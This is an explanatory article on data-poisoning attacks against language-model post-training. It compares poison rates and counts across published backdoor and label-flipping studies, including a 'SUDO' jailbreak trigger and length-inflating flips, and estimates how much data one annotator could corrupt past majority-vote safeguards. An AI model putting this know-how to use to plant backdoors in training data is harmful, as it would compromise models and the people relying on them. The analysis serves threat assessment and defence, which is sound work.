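# Poison rates in experiments and the share of post-training data a real attacker could control

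## Post-training data, poisoning, and how a poison rate is counted

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine learning system through its training data. An attacker inserts or alters some of the examples, a developer unknowingly trains a model on them, and the model then does something the attacker wanted. Attackers have many ways to do this to language models because developers gather training data from many sources, including web pages, paid annotators, users of earlier models, and datasets that strangers have posted online.

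Most evidence about data poisoning comes from experiments in which researchers act as both attacker and developer. They choose how much of the data to corrupt, and in post-training, which turns a raw language model into an assistant, they have often chosen between 1 and 10 percent. A dishonest contractor cannot choose this share and controls only the data that the job provides. The question is therefore which published findings depend on an attacker controlling more of the data than anyone plausibly could. Answering it takes care, because a percentage alone gives little information about what the attacker had to supply.

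### How post-training works

In pretraining, a developer trains a language model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across billions or trillions of tokens, many of them from the web. The resulting model can continue almost any document, but it does not reliably do what a user asks. Post-training then trains the model to follow instructions and human preferences. This stage uses far less data, which people or other models usually produce for that purpose.

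*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes an early and influential post-training recipe, which OpenAI used to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. The recipe has three steps, and each uses a different kind of data.

The first is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, some from the contractors themselves and some from OpenAI's customers. For each prompt x and written answer y, training raises the probability that the model π assigns to y after x by minimising −log π(y | x). The model learns to imitate the answers, so whoever writes them can influence its later behaviour very directly.

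In the second step the contractors only judged. They ranked several of the model's own answers to the same prompt, and each ranking breaks down into preference pairs: one prompt, two answers, and a label saying which is better. OpenAI collected rankings for about 33,000 prompts and used them to train a reward model, a separate network that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a score r(x, y). The usual assumption about how scores relate to human choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

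P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Training adjusts the scores until the formula fits the labels as closely as possible.

The third step is reinforcement learning with an algorithm called PPO. The language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and PPO adjusts the language model to raise its scores. A penalty grows as the language model drifts from its SFT starting point, because the reward model's scores become unreliable on text unlike its training data. OpenAI used about 31,000 prompts for this step, with no human answers or labels attached, so human judgement enters only through the reward model.

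Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to drop the separate reward model. They started from the same objective, reward minus a penalty for drift, and showed that any language model which is optimal for some reward also reveals that reward, in this form:

r(x, y) = β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + a term that depends only on x

π_ref is the SFT model and β sets the strength of the penalty. In a comparison of two answers to one prompt the last term cancels, so the rest can go straight into the Bradley–Terry formula. The method, DPO, then trains the language model on the preference pairs themselves, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. For an attacker the route is shorter. Under PPO a corrupted label must first distort the reward model, and the language model must then happen to produce the answers that the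 distorted model overrates. Under DPO the corrupted pair acts on the language model directly.

Newer recipes add stages and change who supplies the data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a family of fully open models from the Allen Institute for AI that go through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which replaces the learned reward model with a rule-based check, such as whether code passes its tests. Such a stage uses no preference labels, so an attacker who can supply only labels has nothing to corrupt there, although someone still supplies the problems and answer keys. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning in post-training, developers working on reasoning and agents often skip preference tuning altogether. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-stage recipe from Amazon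 whose SFT data come entirely from 17 public datasets, with no new human annotation, so the threat to that SFT stage might come from a malicious contributor to one of those datasets but not from a malicious annotator employed by Amazon.

### Backdoors and untriggered attacks

*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes data poisoning, where the victim runs the training, from model poisoning, where the attacker runs it and hands over a finished model. An attacker who runs the training can poison as much of the data as they like, so the question of plausible rates applies only to data poisoning.

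Poisoned data can install two kinds of behaviour. One is a backdoor, which appears only when a chosen trigger is in the prompt. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) built a harmless backdoor that makes their model switch from English to German after a particular trigger string. Ordinary testing is unlikely to catch this because testers don't type the trigger.

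An untriggered attack changes a model's behaviour on ordinary prompts that contain no secret phrase. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on data in which a few poems and stories mentioned a chosen year, animal, place or name. Afterwards, when users asked for a poem, the models tended to include the chosen detail, such as 1997 or Guatemala.

One would expect the untriggered attack to need more poisoned examples. A good trigger is a string that hardly anyone else uses, so the clean data contain no examples that contradict the backdoor. But honest contributors also write poems, and each poem that doesn't mention Guatemala trains the model against the attack. *PoisonForge* does not really test this expectation, because its clean training examples came from 20 other tasks and included none from the poem or story tasks under attack. An assistant's real training data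 would include many honest poems.

### Three ways to count

Let N be the number of examples in a named dataset and P the number of poisoned ones among them. Let S be the subset of examples that bear on the behaviour under attack, with N_S examples of which P_S are poisoned. Then:

- poison count = P
- poison rate = P / N
- subset rate = P_S / N_S

Suppose an attacker wants a model to stop refusing some kind of dangerous request. The developer's dataset has 1,000,000 examples, 10,000 of which teach refusal, and the attacker poisons 500 of those 10,000. The poison count is 500, the subset rate is 500 / 10,000 = 5 percent, and the poison rate is 500 / 1,000,000 = 0.05 percent. When all the poison is in the subset, the poison rate equals the subset rate times the subset's share of the dataset, here 5 percent of 1 percent. A paper could truthfully report either rate, though they differ by a factor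 of 100.

A poison rate can be measured against the whole dataset or against one subset of it. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, fine-tuned on 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 were refusals, and they state their SFT poison ratio as a fraction of the refusals. Their 2 percent is therefore 90 examples, or about 0.37 percent of the dataset. The difference is much larger in *PoisonForge*, which used ten poisoned examples and 1,000 clean ones. The poisoned examples were about 1 percent of the dataset but 100 percent of the targeted subset, because the training set had no other poems or stories of the targeted kind.

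Dataset size matters just as much. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) gives the sizes of the public Olmo 3 Instruct datasets before filtering, and set beside the InstructGPT and Rufus-Air figures they show how elastic "1 percent" is:

| Dataset | What one example is | Examples | 1 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, SFT | prompt with written answer | about 13,000 | 130 |
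| InstructGPT, reward model | prompt with ranked answers | about 33,000 | 330 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, DPO | preference pair | 259,922 | 2,599 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, SFT | prompt with answer | 2,152,112 | 21,521 |
| Rufus-Air, SFT | prompt with answer, or agent transcript | 9,014,929 | 90,149 |

One person could write 130 answers in a few weeks. Ninety thousand is a different kind of operation, and probably an automated one.

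The same work by an annotator can produce quite different counts of poisoned examples, depending on whether an example means a ranking or a pair. OpenAI's contractors ranked between four and nine answers at a time, and a ranking of K answers yields K(K − 1)/2 preference pairs, so one corrupted ranking could spoil between 6 and 36 pairs.

The poison rate changes again when it is counted in tokens. The ten poisoned examples in *PoisonForge* ran to roughly 3,000 tokens out of 171,000 in a typical configuration, or 1.8 percent by token against 1 percent by example. The gap can be larger. In the Rufus-Air data, coding-agent transcripts make up 6.1 percent of the SFT examples but 19.7 percent of the tokens the model learns to produce, because the transcripts are long. Chang and colleagues report both shares because the share of examples describes where the data came from, while the share of tokens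 better reflects how much each source contributes to training.

Pretraining studies usually count poison in tokens because documents vary widely in length. Souly and colleagues put 250 poisoned documents, about 420,000 tokens, into the training data of models of different sizes. These documents made up 0.0035 percent of the tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest, which was trained on far more clean data, but the attacker's work was the same in both cases. Earlier research had assumed a fixed rate of 0.1 percent, which for the largest model would mean about 155,000 documents of the same average length. The finding by Souly and colleagues that the count can matter more than the rate is a good reason for every study to report both.

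A poison rate can also apply to only one stage of training. Sanderson and colleagues poison SFT and preference data separately and compare ways of dividing a "total" budget of 1.5 percent between the two. Half a percent of their refusals is about 23 examples, while half a percent of their preference pairs is a share of a different dataset, which a different person may have supplied. The sum of the two percentages is convenient for plotting results, but it does not determine how many examples are poisoned or how much work that takes. Repeated passes over the data also increase the model's exposure to poisoned examples without changing the poison rate. *PoisonForge* trains for six passes, so the model is trained on each of its ten poisoned examples six times, for sixty exposures in total.

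### What the attacker can touch

An attacker's budget is the number and share of examples they can insert or alter with the access they have. Access has three dimensions, and a study can be realistic about one while assuming far too much about another.

Volume covers both the number of examples an attacker can get into the dataset and the share of the dataset they make up. Developers sometimes limit volume. OpenAI, for instance, capped each user's contribution to the InstructGPT dataset at 200 prompts.

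Attackers also differ in how much of the content they control. That same user could write any prompt, but a contractor wrote or ranked the answers. An annotator who only ranks receives finished prompts and answers, and can corrupt only the label. A contributor who uploads a whole dataset controls everything in it. Published attacks often mix these kinds of access. Sanderson and colleagues describe their preference attack as label flipping, but besides swapping the preferred and rejected answers, it appends the trigger phrase "I need an honest answer, no games" to the prompt. A contractor who receives finished prompts can swap the answers but can't add the phrase. That contractor would have to use a phrase that already appears in the prompts as the trigger, or do without one.

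Human review of the training data further limits what an attacker can do. Fendley and colleagues call an attack "clean label" if a human checker would agree with every poisoned label. An attacker who has to meet that standard can't use the crudest method, which is to pair a dangerous question with a helpful answer. To get past reviewers, the attacker in *PoisonForge* uses one language model to draft each poisoned story and a second to score how naturally the planted word fits, then keeps the best of up to three drafts.

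The third dimension is the attacker's knowledge. Fendley and colleagues note that many data poisoning papers assume the attacker knows the victim's training procedure and can therefore rehearse and tune the attack beforehand. Some studies give the attacker much less. The *PoisonForge* attacker cannot alter the model's weights, the training code or the order of the examples. In one setting that Sanderson and colleagues test, attackers at different stages know nothing of each other's data, budgets or aims.

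An attacker who wants to poison 5 percent of a developer's refusals has to know roughly how many refusals there are. The Allen Institute publishes its datasets, so anyone can count them. If a developer keeps its data private, an outsider can decide how many examples to submit but can only guess at the rate. A contractor might well manage to submit 500 corrupted examples. But an experiment that chooses those 500 by searching the whole dataset for the most damaging ones assumes that the attacker is an insider, even if the percentage is small.

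## Poison rates in published studies and practitioners' reports of outside access

Researchers who study post-training poisoning have assumed that an attacker controls anywhere from ten examples to more than sixteen thousand, and they usually justify the number in a sentence or two. A 2023 survey of people who build machine learning systems provides some evidence about the access outsiders actually have, but it covers only some of the ways they could get it.

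### Rates, counts and imagined attackers

Much of the early work on poisoning assistants attacked instruction tuning, which is SFT on a broad mix of tasks phrased as instructions. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tried to make a model treat a chosen phrase, such as "James Bond", as a sign of approval even in a hostile sentence. They inserted between 20 and 400 poisoned examples into training data from ten sentiment and toxicity datasets. They don't give poison rates for these counts, but they trained on roughly 500 examples from each dataset, or about 5,000 in all, so the 100 poisoned examples stressed in their abstract come to about 2 percent. In a second attack, they tried to ruin the model's answers on any task whose input mentioned the phrase. In one series of runs, they spread 756 poisoned examples over anywhere from 2 to 72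 of the 756 training tasks.

Shu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning*, planted subtler behaviour. They had GPT-3.5 respond to ordinary questions either with answers that mentioned "McDonald's" or with explanations of why it could not answer, then trained other models on those responses. They tested poisoned responses at 1 to 10 percent of a 52,000-example dataset.

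Two other studies from the same year corrupted preference pairs. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, added the word "SUDO" to prompts and labelled the more harmful answer as the better one, to make the finished model obey any harmful request containing that word. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *RLHFPoison*, flipped only the labels, to make the model write longer answers, which cost users more when a provider charges by the token.

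The table lists these four studies with the experiments by Sun and colleagues and by Sanderson and colleagues from the previous section. Several figures were calculated from the dataset sizes given in the papers.

| Study | The rate is a share of | Poison rate | Poison count | Attacker the authors describe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues, sentiment | about 5,000 examples from ten datasets | 0.4–8% | 20–400 | outside user or contributor |
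| Wan and colleagues, any task | examples from 756 tasks, total unknown | unknown | 756 in one series | outside user or contributor |
| Shu and colleagues | 52,000 instruction examples | 1–10% | 520–5,200 | someone able to inject data |
| Sun and colleagues | 1,010 training examples | about 1% | 10 | someone with no control over weights, code or example order |
| Sanderson and colleagues, SFT | 4,500 refusals out of 24,500 examples | 2% | 90 | attackers at separate training stages |
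| Rando and Tramèr | about 42,500 preference pairs | 0.5–10% | 212–4,253 | annotator who writes prompts and labels answers |
| Wang and colleagues | about 330,000 preference pairs | 5% | about 16,500 | annotator who can only change labels |

Five percent is about 250 examples in Wan and colleagues' sentiment data, 2,600 in Shu and colleagues' data, and, if Wang and colleagues trained on every pair, 16,500 in theirs. The label-flipping attack, at 5 percent, has to corrupt about forty times as many examples as the largest sentiment attack, at 8 percent, even though its poison rate is lower.

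Readers can also use counts to check the rates. Rando and Tramèr give their lowest rate as 0.05 percent in one list and 0.5 percent elsewhere. They print the count of 212 beside it, so readers can work out that 0.5 percent is right and 0.05 percent is a misprint. Without the count, the error would be hard to catch because both rates are plausible for an experiment.

Most of these experiments cannot show whether the poison rate or the number of poisoned examples matters more. Shu and colleagues kept their dataset at one size and varied the amount of poison in it, as did Rando and Tramèr. The rate and the number then rise together, so a stronger effect at 5 percent than at 1 percent fits either explanation. An experiment could separate the two by changing the amount of clean data while holding the amount of poison fixed.

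In one version of their attack, Wang and colleagues used the word "How" in a question as the trigger and flipped only pairs whose prompts contained it. They report that the word appears in less than 25 percent of the data. If they still flipped 5 percent of the whole dataset, they flipped more than 20 percent of the pairs with the trigger.

### How the authors justify the access

Wan and colleagues cite two real cases in which outsiders could supply training data. OpenAI collected prompts from its customers to train InstructGPT, and Super-NaturalInstructions, the academic project whose tasks Wan and colleagues used, invited anyone to submit data. They assume an attacker who can place 50 to 500 examples in a much larger pool of clean ones. A count is helpful because it can be compared with what one person could write, but they give no evidence for the figure. In their sentiment experiment,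 500 examples would have been a tenth of the pool, so the pool was not as large as they assume.

Wan and colleagues concede in an appendix that an attacker's data would be unlikely to get into InstructGPT's training set, because OpenAI used only a small fraction of the queries that customers submitted. Customers also supplied only prompts, while the stronger version of the sentiment attack, which gives a hostile sentence a positive label, needs someone who controls the label. The weaker version is closer to what a customer could do. It uses only correctly labelled examples, and Wan and colleagues argue that it would work even if the developer supplied its own labels.

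*On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* assumes an attacker who can inject "a certain amount of data". To support this, Shu and colleagues mention crowd-sourced annotation projects where volunteers can sign up anonymously. They do not estimate how much one volunteer could contribute, and GPT-4, rather than volunteers, wrote the answers in the dataset they poisoned. In their experiment, each poisoned answer replaces the original answer to the same question, which requires permission to edit the dataset. A volunteer could only add new examples. At these rates, the poisoned percentage is nearly the same either way.

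In Rando and Tramèr's paper, the attacker is an annotator in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which usually means training a reward model and then applying PPO. They argue that RLHF needs so much preference data, and that curating it is so difficult, that it is reasonable to assume an adversary could control some fraction. A larger dataset helps the attacker because reviewers can check a smaller share of it, but it also reduces the share each annotator produces. It is quite plausible that some poison would get past the reviewers of a very large dataset, but the volume of data makes it less likely that one person could produce 5 or 10 percent of it.

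Wang and colleagues object to this attack on other grounds. They call it unrealistic because it adds a trigger word to the prompt, while annotators typically can only adjust rankings. The objection is fair in general, but it doesn't apply to the dataset that Rando and Tramèr used. Their pairs came from Anthropic's public RLHF data, and for each pair the same person wrote the prompt and ranked the answers, so that person could easily have typed "SUDO". Rando and Tramèr themselves suggest giving the two jobs to different people as a defence. The realism of the attack therefore depends on how a company divides up the work.

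The attack that Wang and colleagues propose instead is modest about what the annotator can change and generous about what the annotator knows. It picks the labels to flip in three steps:

1. It keeps the pairs in which the preferred answer is shorter than the rejected one, since flipping these teaches the reward model to favour length.
2. A reward model trained on clean data scores both answers in each pair, and the attack keeps those with the smallest gap |r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)|, up to a quarter of the dataset. Flipping a close call does less damage to the safety training, so the developer is less likely to notice.
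3. Among the pairs that remain, it flips those with the greatest difference in length, up to 5 percent of the dataset.

An annotator working through one pair at a time could manage the first step and could probably approximate the third by eye, but the second requires a reward model trained on everyone else's labels. The attacker must also be able to change whichever 16,500 labels the search selects. In an ordinary project those labels would be scattered among many annotators, so the attack would need an insider.

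Wang and colleagues cite the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a result in voting theory, as their reason to expect dishonest labels. Roughly, it holds that when a group chooses among three or more options, any voting rule that does not simply follow one person's choice will sometimes reward a voter for misreporting their preferences. Even professional annotators may therefore have a motive to lie, but the theorem does not address how many labels any one of them could assign.

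### What a review of 65 papers records

Fendley and colleagues searched the literature from 2018 onward for attacks on the training of language models, selected 65 papers and noted 34 traits of each. One trait was the amount of data poisoned, which they recorded as a percentage, with no field for the number of examples.

Their measure of efficiency has the same gap. They define it as the relationship between the poison rate and other results, chiefly the attack success rate (ASR). For some attacks where the attacker runs the training, the poison rate is instead the fraction of training steps the attacker corrupts, which cannot be compared with a share of the data.

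Individual studies are hard to compare when a review gives only the number of poisoned examples or only their percentage. Fendley and colleagues report that Chen and colleagues (2024), in *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, shifted a model's political leaning with 100 to 500 slanted answers, but they do not give the size of the dataset. They also report that Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-Venom*, succeeded in some cases with 1 percent of the preference data, but they do not give the number of pairs. They contrast that 1 percent with the roughly 5 percent that Rando and Tramèr needed to carry their backdoor through the whole RLHF process, an amount the review calls possibly impractical. Rando and Tramèr's 5 percent is a little over 2,100 pairs, but the comparison omits the dataset size needed to tell whether the 1 percent in *Best-of-Venom*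 was fewer.

The review is more informative about how ASR changes with the poison rate. Efficiency is a focus of 28 of the 65 papers, and several of them find that ASR rises with the poison rate and then levels off. Li and colleagues (2023) used ChatGPT to rewrite the poisoned sentences, and the rewriting served as the trigger. ASR rose steeply as the poison rate went from 1 to 5 percent, but gained little between 5 and 40 percent. Accuracy on clean inputs usually fell by only 1 or 2 percent on average. Many authors consider an attack successful if its ASR is above 90 percent, so a researcher who wants a clear result has a good reason to use a poison rate of about 5 percent, whether or not a real attacker could reach it. This may well explain some of the rates in the table, though none of the authors give it as their reason.

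The poison rate an attack needs also depends on what the attacker can write. Zeng and colleagues (2023) ranked candidate examples by importance and poisoned only the most useful ones. Fendley and colleagues report that this attack reached 90 percent ASR with 0.145 percent of the dataset when the poisoned examples could carry wrong labels, but needed 1.5 percent when every label had to look right to a human checker. An attacker who has to get past a careful reviewer may need about ten times as much poisoned data, so a quoted minimum is hard to interpret without knowing which case it refers to.

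### What practitioners report about outside access

Older research on poisoning assumed attackers who could alter much more of the training data. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2023) surveys this research, with an emphasis on computer vision. Of the 16 papers it lists on attacks meant to lower a model's accuracy in general, 13 altered 10 to 30 percent of the training data and three altered more. Of the 32 papers on backdoors, 20 altered 10 to 30 percent and 12 altered less than 10 percent. By comparison, none of the language-model studies in the table poisons more than 10 percent of its dataset.

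Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, compared this inventory with practitioners' reports about their own systems. Between April and July 2023, they collected anonymous answers from 271 people who worked directly with machine learning models or data. They recruited through personal contacts, social media and online communities, and excluded people who only used products such as ChatGPT. The respondents worked in many industries, including healthcare, cybersecurity and car manufacturing, and about half had models in production.

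Of these respondents, 71.6 percent said outsiders could not access their training data, and 6.6 percent said it was publicly accessible. A backdoor attacker must also be able to send the finished model a prompt containing the trigger, and only 4.7 percent of respondents allowed outsiders access to both the training data and the model. Based on these answers, outsiders could rarely tamper with the final dataset directly.

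A company can lock its dataset and still have filled it with material from the internet, where an attacker could have planted something beforehand. So Grosse and colleagues also asked what fraction of the training data came from public sources. Among respondents whose data was closed to outsiders, the answers were:

| Training data from public sources | Share of these respondents |
|---|---|
| None | 47.1% |
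| 1–5% | 6.6% |
| 5–10% | 9.1% |
| 10–15% | 4.1% |
| 25–50% | 5.0% |
| 50–75% | 7.4% |
| More than 75% | 10.0% |

The remaining 10.7 percent presumably used less than 1 percent public data, did not know, or skipped the question. Grosse and colleagues conclude that companies tend to use either a lot of public data or none, while researchers have mostly studied the range in between. The pattern is probably real, but the questionnaire exaggerates it because the answer options skip from "10–15%" to "25–50%", leaving no option for a respondent with 20 percent public data. That gap lies inside the 10 to 30 percent range that most of the older papers used. Grosse and colleagues had to estimate the share of respondents in this range, and put it at less than 10.7 percent of the total.

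A bigger problem is that the public share of a company's data is only an upper limit on what an attacker could reach through public sources, and usually a very high one. If a company takes 30 percent of its data from web pages by thousands of people, one attacker controls only the pages that they wrote or could edit, and the company may filter some of those out. Grosse and colleagues estimate that an attack requiring 5 percent of the training data could apply to as many as 40.6 percent of their cases, but only if the attacker can corrupt nearly all of the public data wherever there is little of it. They acknowledge that they do not know what quality checks companies apply to such data. The survey is good evidence that an outsider could seldom alter 10 to 30 percent of a company's data, but much weaker evidence that an outsider could alter 5 percent.

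The survey asked what share of the examples an outsider could add, but not how many. It also asked about dataset size, and the most common answers were 1,000 to 100,000 examples and 100,000 to 100 million. One percent of a dataset in these ranges could be anywhere from ten examples to a million.

It is also unclear how well the answers apply to the post-training of language models, because the survey covers machine learning in general and dates from 2023. Grosse and colleagues call it a momentary picture. They found a weak tendency for companies with more mature AI projects to use less public data (a correlation of about −0.24), but the SFT data in Amazon's Rufus-Air recipe come entirely from public datasets. The sample leans towards Europe and North America and has a margin of error of about 6 percent. Respondents could report only the routes they knew about, so Grosse and colleagues caution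 that real exposure may be higher.

For preference data, the survey's main omission is people to whom the company gives access. Its questions concern third parties and public sources, and none mentions annotators or data vendors. The question about access to training data had a middle option, "under access control", which would naturally cover contractors. But Grosse and colleagues do not report it separately, and the two figures they give, 71.6 and 6.6 percent, leave only 21.8 percent of respondents unaccounted for. Most of these probably gave no answer, since about a fifth of respondents skipped other questions in the same part of the survey. If so, the 71.6 percent includes companies that restrict access as well as companies that allow none, and a firm with a hundred outside annotators could be counted with a firm that has no annotators.

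## How much data one annotator or user can supply

The practitioner survey did not ask about paid annotators, but how much data one of them supplies is fairly easy to estimate. Several developers have published how many annotators they hired and how many examples those annotators produced, which gives the average per person. The busiest annotator can produce several times the average, and a determined attacker would try to match that.

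### Workforces and who does the work

If the 40 or so contractors who worked on InstructGPT had split the work equally, each would have supplied 2.5 percent of it, or about 830 of the 33,207 prompts with rankings and 320 of the 12,725 SFT examples. The real split was surely uneven, but even the average is high, because OpenAI wanted a small team. Ouyang and colleagues explain that it was easier to communicate closely with a few people who did the task full-time. One contractor's writing could also appear in several training examples, because contractors sometimes wrote an instruction with several sample questions and answers, which OpenAI then combined in different ways.

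Anthropic's public preference data had more annotators, but a few of them produced most of it. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) lists 115 annotators and 169,352 comparisons for the dataset, so each annotator supplied about 1,470 comparisons on average, or 0.9 percent. But *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that roughly 20 prolific workers produced about 80 percent of the data. Those 20 averaged 4 percent each, so at least one supplied 4 percent or more, while the other 95 averaged about 0.2 percent. These shares are rough because the two papers' counts may come from different stages of the project.

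How Anthropic paid workers seems to have affected how much data each one supplied. It regularly sent its high-priority tasks to a group of about 30 "select" workers. Half came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace that pays for each small online task, and half from the freelancing site Upwork, where Anthropic could easily pay by the hour. The Mechanical Turk half usually produced 80 to 85 percent of the group's comparisons in a given week. That is more than 5 percent per person, against little more than 1 percent for the Upwork half, so an attacker would prefer to be in the Mechanical Turk half. Bai and colleagues say that the Mechanical Turk workers took on more tasks and had a reason to finish conversations quickly.

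These shares don't apply directly to Rando and Tramèr's attack, which poisoned only the red-team part of the data, where workers tried to provoke harmful answers. Anthropic gave many of its red-team tasks to a separate group of workers on a less regular schedule, and may have divided that work among workers differently.

The amount one volunteer can supply is harder to estimate. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes an open project in which more than 13,500 volunteers wrote and ranked messages in simulated conversations with an assistant. They submitted 152,867 messages, an average of about 11 per person, but a small number of "power users" contributed a significant proportion. The paper shows this in a chart without giving a figure. The project encouraged heavy use by awarding points and ranking contributors on leaderboards. Kilcher and colleagues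 also think some users may have entered text automatically, in which case working hours would not limit how much one person can supply.

Some newer preference datasets use far larger workforces. *Cultivating Pluralism* introduces Community Alignment, which has 3,603 annotators from five countries. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe an NVIDIA dataset with more than 6,400 annotators, recruited and managed by the data companies Scale AI and Translated. A vendor that employs many annotators could control much more of the data than any one of them. MultiPref had 227 annotators, according to *ResponseRank* (2025). At the small end, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) kept 821 judgments from 87 participants. The table also includes PRISM, an earlier dataset that *Cultivating Pluralism* includes in its comparison. The averages are calculated from the published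 totals.

| Dataset | Contributors | What they supplied | Average per person | Average share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, reward model | about 40 | 33,207 prompts with rankings | 830 | 2.5% |
| Memory-use preferences | 87 | 821 judgments | 9 | 1.1% |
| Anthropic helpful and harmless | 115 | 169,352 comparisons | 1,470 | 0.9% |
| MultiPref | 227 | 10,461 pairs, four labels each | 184 labels | 0.4% |
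| PRISM | 1,500 | 27,172 comparisons | 18 | 0.07% |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 233,319 comparisons | 65 | 0.03% |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | over 6,400 | 40,476 pairs, three to five labels each | 19–32 labels | under 0.02% |
| OpenAssistant | over 13,500 | 152,867 messages | 11 | under 0.01% |

*Cultivating Pluralism* also reports medians for two of these datasets, 67 comparisons per annotator for Community Alignment and 19 for PRISM. Both are close to the averages. A few very busy annotators would have pulled the averages well above the medians, so probably nobody dominated either dataset. But both projects set out to record the views of many different people, and a company that wants consistent labels may prefer a small team, as OpenAI did.

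### What a month of work amounts to

An annotator who spends 5 minutes on each comparison and works 8 hours a day completes 96 comparisons a day, or about 2,100 in a month of 22 working days. A month's work is 5 percent of a dataset of 42,500 pairs, about the size that Rando and Tramèr poisoned, and 0.2 percent of a dataset of one million pairs. At this rate, Rando and Tramèr's smallest attack, with 212 pairs, would take just over two days. The roughly 16,500 flipped labels in *RLHFPoison* would take about eight months.

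The example assumes that the annotator can take on unlimited tasks, poisons every comparison, and has none filtered out, and that the developer collects one label per pair and keeps the project open for the whole month. The 5 minutes per comparison is also an assumption, and real projects vary a lot. Anthropic's last batch of data had 22,000 comparisons, collected over about five weeks. If the select workers produced all of it, and the 15 or so from Mechanical Turk produced 80 percent, each of those 15 averaged about 47 comparisons per working day, half the assumed pace. This average may understate how fast a full-time annotator could work, because some of them probably worked part-time, and Bai and colleagues left out comparisons in which the worker expressed only the weakest preference.

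Other tasks go much faster. *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (2025) paid Mechanical Turk workers one cent per comparison to evaluate a model. At 5 minutes per comparison, they would have earned 12 cents an hour, so they presumably spent only seconds on each. Someone who took 30 seconds per comparison could make 960 in an eight-hour day, although 30 seconds is too short to read two long answers carefully.

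A longer project doesn't increase an annotator's share unless the annotator also outworks everyone else. If a team has W people and one of them works k times as fast as each of the others, that person's share is

k / (k + W − 1)

however long the project lasts. To supply 5 percent of the data in a team of 40, an attacker has to do about twice as much as each colleague. In a team of 115 it takes six times as much, which is demanding but not absurd given how unevenly Anthropic's workers contributed. Among 3,603 annotators it takes about 190 times as much, which the developer would surely notice. The number of examples is another matter, because an attacker in a large workforce can still submit a few hundred if the developer sets no limit per person.

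### Controls that shrink the budget

The most direct safeguard is to have several people label each pair, but many projects don't. Ouyang and colleagues say only one contractor labelled most of the InstructGPT comparisons, to save money. Anthropic's data and PRISM also had one annotator per prompt. MultiPref has four labels per pair, but *ResponseRank* picks one of them at random for training to imitate typical practice. With one label per pair, an attacker who supplies 2.5 percent of the labels controls 2.5 percent of the pairs.

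Now suppose the developer collects three labels for each pair and takes the majority. An attacker has opened several accounts, which together supply a share s of all the labels. If the developer assigns pairs at random and the honest annotators always agree with each other, the attacker wins a pair only when at least two of its three labels come from these accounts. The probability of that is

3s²(1 − s) + s³ = 3s² − 2s³

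For s = 2.5 percent, this is about 0.18 percent, so in a dataset of 42,500 pairs the attacker would control about 78 pairs instead of about 1,060. To control 5 percent of the pairs, the attacker's accounts would have to supply about 13.5 percent of the labels. A lone annotator with one vote per pair never has a majority, however many pairs they label.

Most of this protection comes from assigning tasks at random. If the attacker's accounts could choose their own tasks, two of them could label the same pairs and win the vote on each one. An attacker with 2.5 percent of the labels would then control 3.75 percent of the pairs, compared with 2.5 percent if the developer had collected only one label per pair.

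The other assumption, that honest annotators agree, also favors the defender. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other only about 73 percent of the time. When two honest annotators disagree on a pair, a dishonest third annotator decides the label. If one of 40 contractors were dishonest, the work were divided equally, and each pair got three labels, that contractor would label 7.5 percent of the pairs. The other two labels would conflict on about 27 percent of those, so the dishonest contractor would decide about 2 percent of all pairs, although an honest third vote would often have gone the same way.

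The value of those deciding votes depends on the attack. Honest annotators are most likely to split on close calls, and they would seldom disagree that instructions for a murder are worse than a refusal, so the votes are of little use for making a model prefer harmful answers. The votes are more useful to an attacker who wants longer answers and, like the one in *RLHFPoison*, already targets close calls.

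For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang, Zeng and colleagues at NVIDIA used a stricter rule than a majority vote. They collected three to five labels per pair on a scale from −3 to 3, kept the three that agreed best, and discarded the pair if those three differed by more than two points. They averaged the three labels for each remaining pair, and did not train their reward models on pairs whose average rounded to zero. A single dishonest annotator cannot reverse the result if two honest annotators agree, but can get a pair with only three labels discarded by giving an extreme label. An attacker could remove data from training this way, though a person with an average workload would see only about one pair in two thousand.

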